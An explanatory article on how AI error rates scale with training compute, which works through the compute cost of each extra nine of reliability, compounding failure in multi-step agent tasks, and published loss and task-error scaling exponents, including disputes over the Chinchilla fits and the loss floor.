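# Power-law scaling of AI error and the compute cost of each additional nine of reliability

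## Nines of reliability and the arithmetic of power laws

A nine is a unit of reliability. A system has one nine if it succeeds on 90% of attempts, two at 99%, and three at 99.9%. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Engineers who run large online services have long measured reliability this way. AI developers now do too, because a language model that completes a task nine times in ten makes a good demonstration but still needs supervision.

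Developers improve these models largely by using more computation to train them. The gains tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold cut in error requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. That factor may be 100 or 10^20, depending on the exponent.

### Error rate, compute and loss

The error rate E is the share of attempts at a task that fail. The number of nines is −log10(E), so an error rate of 0.001 gives three nines. The number can be fractional, so 99.5% success is 2.3 nines and 50% success is 0.3. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running its services, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day. With a target of four nines, 250 of those requests may fail.

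Percentages make differences at the upper end of this scale look small. Reliability of 99.9% is less than a tenth of a percentage point below 99.999%, but over a million queries it means 1,000 failures instead of 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) makes this point about models that have to refuse harmful requests, where a single failure may matter.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated it as six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens takes about 2×10^20 FLOP. GPT-4 took roughly 2×10^25, according to Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox*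 (2025).

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one in twenty has a loss of 3.0. Loss is different from an error rate because it can exceed 1 and is not a count of failed tasks.

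A power law ties error to compute like this:

E = A·C^(−α)

Taking logarithms gives log10(E) = log10(A) − α·log10(C), a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. The constant A sets the line's height. The same form can describe loss, with L in place of E. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for loss and noted that the line must flatten before loss reaches zero. The arithmetic below leaves out any such flattening, so it gives the compute needed for a nine in the favourable case.

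### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described going from demo to product as "a march of nines," a phrase others have since picked up. He said in the same October 2025 interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "every single nine is the same amount of work."

He was explaining why self-driving cars have taken so long. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and around 2014 he took a Waymo ride through Palo Alto that he remembered as perfect. A demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. In about five years at Tesla, his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he said he did not know the exact number. He expects similarly slow progress for any software in which a mistake can do serious harm, such as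 code that guards people's personal data.

"Work" is a loose word, and the claim changes with what one puts in its place.

Read as a claim about engineering effort, Karpathy's remark means that a team works about as hard for the fourth nine as for the second. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing as a guest for VentureBeat, reads it this way and lists the work: strict formats for every tool call, validators, bounded retries, and a regression test for every incident. This fits Karpathy's description of finding one pocket of bad behaviour after another once a product is in real use. But Google's engineers report that, in their experience, an increment of reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment", partly because it requires redundant machines and partly because it takes engineers away from building features. Neither side offers measurements, and the count of "two or three nines"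 at Tesla is too rough to show that each took the same effort.

If the claim is about calendar time, it means that nines arrive at a steady pace. Two or three in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. That pace alone doesn't show how spending changed, because a team that spends ten times as much on each nine as on the one before can still deliver them at equal intervals if its budget grows fast enough.

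"The same" can also mean that each nine multiplies compute by the same factor, as a power law implies. Karpathy did not say this, and it conflicts with his words if "work" means operations performed, because each multiplication adds far more operations than the one before.

### What one more nine costs

Suppose that compute C₁ gives an error rate E₁, and that the aim is an error rate E₂ one tenth as large. Both points lie on the same power law:

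E₁ = A·C₁^(−α) and E₂ = A·C₂^(−α)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes A and leaves

E₁/E₂ = (C₂/C₁)^α = 10

Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives the compute multiple per nine:

C₂/C₁ = 10^(1/α)

The compute multiple for each additional nine doesn't depend on A or the starting error, so going from 90% to 99% takes the same multiple as going from 99.99% to 99.999%. Each multiple applies to all the compute used so far, so adding k nines multiplies the total by 10^(k/α). The total therefore grows geometrically, and the last nine accounts for nearly all of it.

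| Exponent α | Compute multiple to halve the error | Compute multiple per nine | Compute multiple for three nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 million | 10^20 | 10^60 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | 10^10 | 10^30 |
| 0.3 | about 10 | about 2,150 | 10^10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 1 million |

Small differences in the exponent greatly change the compute needed for each additional nine. With an exponent of 0.5, adding a nine is a large engineering project. With an exponent of 0.05, a developer starting from GPT-4's training compute would need about 2×10^45 FLOP to add one, so they could never do it by scaling compute alone.

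Kaplan and colleagues found the exponent of 0.05 for loss, and their chart supports the first column. By Forethought's reading of the chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. The essay explains that this is easy to miss because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit, so the line runs from corner to corner whatever its exponent. Only the numbers along the axes show that compute rises by six orders of magnitude while loss falls by less than one. Loss and task error are different quantities and may well have different exponents, so 10^20 is not a forecast of the compute needed for each additional nine.

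An exponent of 0.5 is also familiar outside training, since the standard error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. A tenfold gain in precision therefore requires a hundred times as many samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* calculates that estimating a failure rate of 10^(−5) to within 10^(−6) takes about 10 million samples. Estimating it to within 10^(−7) would take a billion. Google's hundredfold increments would also match an exponent of 0.5 if each increment means one nine.

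Conversely, multiplying compute by a factor m adds α·log10(m) nines. Forethought estimates that compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A 70-fold increase adds 0.9 of a nine at an exponent of 0.5, a little over half a nine at 0.3, and less than a tenth of a nine at 0.05.

### From compute to years

Written in nines, the power law becomes

nines = −log10(A) + α·log10(C)

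If compute grows by a factor g every year, then log10(C) rises by log10(g) every year, and therefore

nines per year = α·log10(g)

If compute grows by a constant factor g each year, each additional nine takes the same amount of time. With α at 0.3 and compute growing fourfold a year (the rate Forethought takes from the research group Epoch AI), the formula gives 0.18 nines a year, or one nine every five and a half years. Tenfold growth would shorten that to three years and four months. Because the formula uses the logarithm of g, doubling the number of nines gained each year requires squaring g, which here means sixteenfold growth a year instead of fourfold.

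Adding nines at a steady pace therefore requires exponential growth in compute. If a developer instead buys the same amount of compute every year and uses all of it to extend a single training run, total compute is proportional to the number of years t, and the gain in nines since year one is α·log10(t). At an exponent of 0.5, the first additional nine arrives in year 100 and the second in year 10,000. A developer who spends the same budget on a new model each year gains no further nines from compute and needs better methods, which lower A or change the exponent.

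Karpathy's team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or 0.4 to 0.6 a year. If compute grew fourfold a year and were the only source of progress, that pace would require an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. Tesla's data, methods and hardware all changed over those years, so this calculation doesn't measure anything about its cars. But it suggests that a team can match that pace only if task error falls far more steeply than loss does, or if much of the progress comes from something other than training compute.

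### When each nine adds a fixed amount

Error can also fall exponentially:

E = A·10^(−C/K)

Here K is the fixed amount of compute that each additional nine requires, so total compute grows linearly with the number of nines. If the first nine takes one unit of compute, two, three and four nines take 2, 3 and 4 units in total. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and the same starting point, they take 100, 10,000 and 1 million units.

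In this case, each additional nine takes "the same amount of work", measured in compute. A flat yearly compute budget adds nines at a steady rate, and a growing budget adds them at an increasing rate.

Redundancy can produce such a curve. If one machine fails 10% of the time, two that fail independently are both down 1% of the time, and three are all down 0.1% of the time. Each added machine costs the same and adds a nine. This arithmetic holds only if the failures are independent. Mungel warns that outages in shared parts, such as logins, rate limits and connectors, will dominate the failures of an AI workflow, and adding copies doesn't protect against a fault they all share.

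On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, while exponential decay bends downwards ever more steeply. Over a small range of compute the two can look alike, and any two measurements of a falling error rate fit both. The difference in how much compute each additional nine requires becomes apparent only at larger amounts of compute.

### Why long jobs need so many nines

For a single question, 99% may be plenty. It is much less impressive for a job of many steps. If a job needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the whole job succeeds with probability

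p^n

At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 |

A job with ten times as many steps needs one more nine per step to be equally reliable. When failures are rare, the error rate of an n-step job is roughly n times the error rate of each step, so the nines needed per step are the nines wanted for the job plus log10(n). For a 100-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step needs four nines, or 99.99% reliability.

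*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. A model with per-step success rate p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with overall success rate s, and this number rises steeply as p nears 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible job ten times longer. The paper concludes that progress can seem to stall on short tests while its economic value keeps rising. That is right, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for each nine. If error per step follows a power law in compute C, job length grows only as C^α, so a job ten times longer takes 10^(1/α) times the compute, the same as an additional nine.

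The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's data of early 2025, this horizon doubled every seven months. Ord assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. The 99% horizon is then about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine divides it by ten. If horizons double every seven months, the risk per minute halves every seven months. Each further nine requires a tenfold cut in risk, or 3.3 halvings, which takes about two years for a task of fixed length. That is close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla, though the two estimates are otherwise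 unrelated. If horizons doubled every four months, each nine would take about 13 months.

Real steps are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate reliability. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without written-out reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy over the whole sequence fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors the more they saw in their own history. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. A task that requires a flawless run fails at the first error, so the effect matters for tasks where a model can still recover, because earlier errors make recovery harder. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey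 of long-running agents, argues that noticing and repairing failures now matters more than the quality of single steps.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on software tasks both singly and in chains. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, which predicts a 35% pass rate for a chain of 20 if segments are independent. The actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, since the test does not recheck every earlier step. The rest plausibly comes from clustered failures, since a model that completes the start of a job tends to complete the end. Independent segments would need a 98.4% pass rate to match the observed figure, so clustering and lenient grading together raised the effective reliability of each segment by about half a nine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n only as a baseline, because recovery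 from errors and dependence between steps can move the actual success rate far from it.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of constant risk and accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the horizon data cannot show this. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones produce most of the early failures, and the average curve flattens even when the risk within every task is constant or rising. Zhao's solution is to run the same tasks repeatedly and measure how often two runs agree. On METR's first dataset, this gives evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify. On the second dataset, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

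The dispute matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Under the rule that reliability falls by one nine when task length grows tenfold, this is an uncertainty of 1.3 nines.

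## Measured exponents for language-model loss

The compute needed for each additional nine of reliability depends on the exponent, which researchers have measured most thoroughly for loss. Published exponents for compute range from 0.05 to about 0.18. Halving the measured quantity takes about a million times the compute at the low end and about 50 times at the high end. Much of this gap arises because some teams measured the whole loss, while others measured only the excess above a floor that no model can get below.

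### Straight lines towards zero

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They isolated the effect of model size by training each model almost until it stopped improving. They isolated the effect of data by training a large model on increasingly large subsets and stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. For compute, they took the lowest loss any model reached at each budget.

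| Resource | Exponent | Multiple needed to halve total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 9,100 |
| Data | 0.095 | about 1,500 |
| Compute | 0.050 | about 1 million |

The compute exponent was 0.057 in the raw data, but every run had processed the same number of tokens per update, which wastes compute. Correcting for that waste lowered the exponent to 0.050, and the corrected trend was the one trusted for predicting larger models.

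Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in any of the lines, but they knew the lines must eventually flatten because text is never fully predictable. Their equations also contradicted each other at large scale. They estimated that the data needed for efficient training grow with compute, C, only as C^0.26. That data growth lets loss fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), yet their compute line falls as C^(−0.05). The two lines cross at roughly 9×10^23 FLOP, where the loss is about 1.7, and the laws must fail at or before that point. They guessed that 1.7 might be close to the true unpredictability of text, though they thought the crossing could be off by a factor of ten either way.

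GPT-4 used more than 20 times the compute at which the lines cross. Extending the compute line to GPT-4 gives a loss of 1.43, well under the guessed floor. So the exponent of 0.05 describes the models of 2020 but is a poor guide to what a developer gets for more compute now.

### A curve with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the equation. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

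L = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits loss with the equation L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, interpreted in the paper as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is the added loss from finite training data. The published values are 1.69 for L₀, 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

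A training run normally shrinks the size of its updates on a planned schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models. A run stopped partway through a long schedule ends with a higher loss than one planned for the shorter length, so training on few tokens looked worse than it was. This contributed to their advice that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues also matched the schedule to the length of each run, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

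"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its recipe against the older one at 10^21 FLOP. Its 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed the older advice. Chinchilla, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, then clearly outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute. The older fit of loss against compute was therefore based on the best models from a suboptimal recipe, which is one reason to expect its exponent to differ.

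### From two exponents to one

The Chinchilla equation has separate exponents for parameters and data. A developer deciding how much compute to buy needs a single exponent for compute, which can be calculated from these two.

Training compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. Putting D = C/(6N) into the equation and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

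a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The two penalties thus keep a fixed ratio to each other at every budget, and halving the excess loss means halving both. The first takes 2^(1/a) times the parameters and the second takes 2^(1/b) times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it has to grow by 2^(1/a + 1/b). A power law in compute with exponent α would need 2^(1/α) for the same step, and therefore

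1/α = 1/a + 1/b, or α = ab/(a + b)

The compute exponent is always smaller than both a and b, and when a and b are equal, it is half their value. Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar rule, in which the reciprocal of the compute exponent is the sum of the reciprocals of their exponents for parameters, batch size and training steps.

With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, α is 0.154, and halving the excess loss takes 91 times as much compute. The table uses less rounded figures where they exist.

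| Fit | Floor | a | b | Compute exponent | Compute multiple to halve excess loss | Compute multiple to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 | 2.9 million |
| Epoch AI's 2024 replication | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 | 410,000 |
| Refit on the C4 web dataset, 2023 | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 51 | 470,000 |
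| Refit on the FineWeb-Edu dataset, 2026 | not given | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.110 | 560 | 1.3 billion |

Hoffmann and colleagues used 1/2 as the theoretical benchmark for both a and b and urged researchers to find methods that raise them. If both reached 1/2, the compute exponent would be 0.25, and halving the excess loss would take 16 times the compute.

### How firmly the data fix these numbers

The original Chinchilla fit was flawed. It implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio their two other methods supported. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated the discrepancy for Epoch AI, using data they recovered from a chart in the original paper's PDF. Each dot's position gave a training run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01.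 A new fit to 240 of these runs implied about 20 tokens per parameter.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two causes for the poor fit of the published Chinchilla scaling law. First, the original paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss from limited data by about 13% for a typical dataset. Second, the fitting software stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such narrow confidence intervals, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

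The replication reports a standard error of 0.02 for both a and b. If both are off by that much in the same direction, halving excess loss takes about 40 or 60 times as much compute, instead of 49. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about the form of the curve or for the fitting procedure sometimes missing the best curve.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how much uncertainty those two assumptions leave out. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction. They then searched for curves of the same form that matched the data at least as well but gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. These extreme curves disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 on the compute needed to reach a target loss. Some of this disagreement arises because the standard procedure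 misses the best fit, by 2% to 180% in fitting error. Better software won't remove all of it, because on synthetic data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold, far more than the difference between 49 and 88.

The floor is the hardest term to estimate. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the data constrain it only weakly and that the other coefficients shift to compensate. The table above shows the same pattern, with the lowest floor, 1.69, paired with an exponent of 0.155, and the floors of 1.82 and 1.87 paired with exponents of 0.178 and 0.176. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the Epoch AI fit divides a total loss of 1.97 into a floor of 1.82 and an excess of 0.16. That floor is 0.12 above the lowest estimate, a difference equal to most of the excess. *Skaling* avoids having to estimate the floor by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of models, which cancels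 it out. This reduced the Chinchilla equation's error in predicting models far from those used in the fit from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another.

Scaling-law fits generally extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla equation describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the low-compute runs, the equation poorly predicted the losses of larger runs, which used up to 50 times the compute of any run in the fit. The errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

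The other refits show how far the exponent depends on the training data and the method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and assumed that a and b were equal. Its agreement with Epoch AI's result is therefore less independent than it looks. The much lower exponent of 0.110 comes from *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. That fit relies on a popular shortcut, which is to train models of several sizes at each compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in this shortcut, so 0.110 need not replace the older values. It does show that the exponent has to be measured again for each new dataset and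 recipe. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model".

### The scaling paradox and the "wall"

The best-known pessimistic readings start from Kaplan and colleagues' exponents. In his Forethought essay on the scaling paradox, Toby Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve a power above 3. Ord argues that better algorithms don't change this, because they divide the compute needed by about three each year without changing the exponent.

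People who knew these figures still invested in scale, and did well out of it. Ord explains this by noting that AI experiments in 2020 were so cheap that budgets could grow thousands of times over, and that a model's financial value may rise far faster than any technical measure of its quality. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He thinks the Chinchilla results make things worse, because their loss curve bends away from a straight line on a log-log plot, so loss falls even more slowly than under a power law.

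In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025), who come from computational science, treat loss like the error of a simulation. Simulations of high-dimensional systems often use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer from random samples. Their error falls with an exponent of 1/2, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples, which scientists already find difficult. For language models, Coveney and Succi calculate that the same improvement would take ten billion times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, and 10^20 times the compute with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05. They conclude that it is "intractable by any reasonable measure" to make language models reliable enough for science. They don't claim that progress has stopped, and they see no sign so far of a wall in the strict sense, which would be a negative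 exponent, where more resources make the results worse.

They caution that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", since zero loss may not be the right target and a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. This caveat weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. The error of a simulation is its distance from the exact solution. For next-token prediction, the exact solution is the true set of probabilities, and a model that had learned them would still have a loss equal to the entropy of the text. The counterpart of simulation error is therefore the excess loss above that entropy. On the fits in the table above, a tenfold cut in excess loss takes between 410,000 and 1.3 billion times the compute. That is still far more than the factor of 100 for Monte Carlo, so their broad complaint about diminishing returns holds, but the figure of 10^20 doesn't.

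The floor also undermines part of Ord's case. If no model can have a loss below 1.82, his accuracy measure can never exceed 0.55, and a 20th-power law cannot hold as accuracy approaches that limit. A floor also produces the bend that he counts against Chinchilla, because only the loss above the floor forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Some of the bend may have another cause, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that the first, middle and last thirds of their best models gave different trends, which they left for later work.

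### The dispute over the floor

In June 2026 the pessimists Succi, Coveney and Hansen responded, in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, to the objection that exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 are artefacts of ignoring the floor, which they call the "pedestal". They attribute the objection to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), who built a small artificial network that has to store more features than it has dimensions, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. The network's loss was inversely proportional to its width, and Liu, Liu and Gore found that real language models and the Chinchilla law agree with this. A Transformer's parameter count grows as the cube of its width when its depth grows in proportion to its width, so their result corresponds to an exponent of about 1/3 for parameters, close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

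One can check the objection against Kaplan and colleagues' own line. At any point on a curve with a floor,

exponent of total loss = exponent of excess loss × (excess loss / total loss)

At 2×10^20 FLOP, about the top of their range, the line gives a total loss of 2.55. Subtracting their guessed floor of 1.7 leaves an excess of 0.85, a third of the total, so an exponent of 0.05 on the total is equivalent to 0.15 on the excess, the same as in the Chinchilla fit. The floor can therefore account for the whole gap between the two studies for the largest models of 2020. For the smallest models, where the loss was about 6, the same correction raises the exponent to only 0.07, so other differences, such as the training schedules and the models' tiny size, must explain the rest of the gap.

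Succi and colleagues accept that the floor exists but argue that it makes no difference to sustainability. They define a "running exponent" as the slope of total loss on logarithmic axes at a given scale, which is the left-hand side of the formula above. They show that a running exponent starting at 1/3 drops quickly to between 0.05 and 0.1 as models grow. Even if the floor were only 1% of the loss at the smallest scale, it would dominate beyond a scale of about a million. Modern models are far larger than that, so in their view the small exponents are relevant to them, rather than the Chinchilla exponent.

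Their 1/3 is Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, and the exponent for compute is about half as large. This mistake doesn't favor their argument, because a smaller starting exponent would have made the running exponent lower. The main difficulty appears when the running exponent is calculated further along the curve, here using Epoch AI's fit and the best split between parameters and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Excess loss | Running exponent |
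|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 1.11 | 0.068 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| 10^25 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The last two rows lie beyond the runs behind the fit, so their exact values are uncertain. They confirm that the floor dominates, as Succi and colleagues say, since it makes up 95% of the loss at 10^25 FLOP. But the running exponent keeps falling towards zero rather than settling between 0.05 and 0.1, while each hundredfold increase in compute still divides the excess loss by 2.3. The same happens with anything that approaches a limit above zero. Adding a constant to the error of a Monte Carlo simulation would also make its running exponent fall towards zero, without making the simulation less efficient. A small running exponent therefore reflects the floor's large share of the loss and doesn't measure how fast the excess loss is shrinking.

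Succi and colleagues also object to the floor in principle. The error of a sound numerical method must vanish with unlimited resources, and they regard any remainder as a defect. But a remainder should be expected in text, because some of it is unpredictable. If a story reports the roll of a fair die, the best possible model gives each face a probability of one sixth, and its loss on that token is ln 6, or 1.79, however many such stories it was trained on. This is almost exactly the fitted floor, so on average the next token of web text would be about as unpredictable as a die roll even to an ideal predictor. A model that had reached the floor would have no errors left that more training could correct.

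However, the fitted floor may include more than the entropy of text. It is the loss that remains when one extends the fitted curve to infinite parameters and data. If Transformers could not learn some pattern at any size, the floor would also include the resulting loss. Pessimists could fairly raise this point, but they would need an independent estimate of the entropy of text to know how much it matters.

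### Why a loss exponent does not price a nine

Suppose that one token in every hundred decides whether a model's answer is right, and that training raises the probability of the correct token there from 90% to 99%. If the model picks tokens according to these probabilities, its accuracy also rises from 90% to 99%, a gain of one nine. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.010, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.001. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting values, so a drop of 0.001 would be too small to distinguish from this variation.

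A model may also lower its excess loss by getting better at guessing an author's phrasing or punctuation, while failing just as many tasks as before. A compute multiple of 50 or 500 for halving the excess loss therefore can't be used as the multiple for halving a failure rate. The exponent for failures has to come from tests that count them.

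## Measured exponents for task error rates

Studies that plot failures directly against resources give exponents from 0.02 to about 0.5, so each additional nine requires anywhere from about 100 to 10^50 times the resources. The studies cover different tasks and measure different resources, with some using compute and others the number of training examples. The lowest exponents come from comparing models that different teams built in different ways.

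### A regression across published models

For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) searched 1,058 papers for the error rates and computing needs of neural networks on five benchmarks. ImageNet tests whether a model can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The other four cover finding objects in pictures (MS COCO), answering questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), tagging names in news text (CoNLL 2003) and translating English into French (WMT 2014). Most papers gave too little detail about computation to be useful, so the main ImageNet analysis covers 51 models and the others cover 13 to 33 each.

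The team measured compute in two ways. Computation per network pass is the number of operations needed to run a model once on one input, which leaves out how much data the model was trained on. Hardware burden is the number of processors times their rated speed times the training time. This measure is closer to training compute, but it also counts operations the chips could have done but didn't.

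Thompson and colleagues defined performance as the reciprocal of the error rate, so one more nine means ten times the performance. ImageNet error fell with a slope of −0.11 against computation per pass on logarithmic axes. Computation therefore grows as about the 9th power of performance, and each additional nine takes about 10^9 times as much computation. The 95% interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, so the multiple could be from ten million to about 80 trillion. A fit to the best models at each level of computation, instead of the average ones, gave an 11th power.

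Measured against hardware burden, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet and 7.7 for question answering, so each additional nine multiplies the burden by about 10^14 and 50 million, respectively. For the other three tasks, the exponent was around 50, or a factor of 10^50 per nine, but this figure is weak evidence about reliability. Translation "error" here is one minus BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and even a good human translator scores well below 1. Object detection also uses a graded score rather than a count of failures.

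For comparison, the paper gives a rough theoretical limit. Even if error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, the network has to grow in proportion to the data, so compute grows with the square of the data. The exponent for compute is then 1/4, and each additional nine takes 10,000 times as much compute.

### The forecast for 5% and 1% error

The best ImageNet model in the analysis had an error rate of 11.5% and a hardware burden of about 10^23 FLOP. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take about 10^5 times more computing and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the time. Reaching 1% would take 10^14 times more computing. They gave these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend this much.

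These figures assume a power law. The team also fitted a curve on which the reciprocal of error rises by a fixed amount, 0.87 for ImageNet, with every tenfold increase in compute. They call this the exponential model because the compute required grows exponentially with performance. It is the opposite of the favourable case, in which error falls exponentially with compute. Under the exponential model, each additional nine requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. For ImageNet, the multiple is about 10^103 to go from 90% to 99% accuracy and about 10^1034 to go from 99% to 99.9%.

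The power law and the exponential model fit about equally well. The power law explained 45% of the variation for ImageNet and 68% for question answering, compared with 48% and 76% for the exponential model, and did slightly better on the other three tasks. These percentages refer to differently transformed errors, so small gaps between them mean little. But for 5% error on ImageNet, the exponential model projects 10^13 times more compute, while the power law projects 10^5. For 1% error, the exponential model projects 10^106 times more. The data were therefore not enough to determine whether such a goal would take a very large amount of compute or be impossible.

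*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) provided a partial check the next year. It reports an ImageNet error of 9.55% for ViT-G/14, an image model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model's forward pass takes 965 billion operations per image, and the training run was equivalent to 5 million steps of 4,096 images each. If the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, training took about 6×10^22 FLOP.

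The power law with an exponent of 1/14 predicts that reducing error from 11.5% to 9.55% takes 13 times the compute, or a hardware burden of roughly 10^24 FLOP. ViT-G's burden was about 2×10^23 FLOP if its chips ran at a third of their rated speed. The power law therefore probably overestimated the compute needed for this step severalfold, although the starting figure is only accurate to the nearest power of ten. Better methods could explain the gap. When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to their regression, three years of algorithmic progress had about the same effect as ten times the compute.

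This step covers only about a fifth of the distance from 11.5% to 5% on a logarithmic scale, so most of the forecast remains untested. A run at the projected 10^28 FLOP would use 500 times GPT-4's training compute.

For question answering, reducing the error from 4.6% to 1% was forecast to require about 10^5 times the compute. This forecast is harder to interpret because the human score on SQuAD corresponds to an error of 8.8%. A model that already agrees with the reference answers more often than people do may gain its next few points by matching the annotators' habits rather than by becoming more reliable.

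### Why published models blur the exponent

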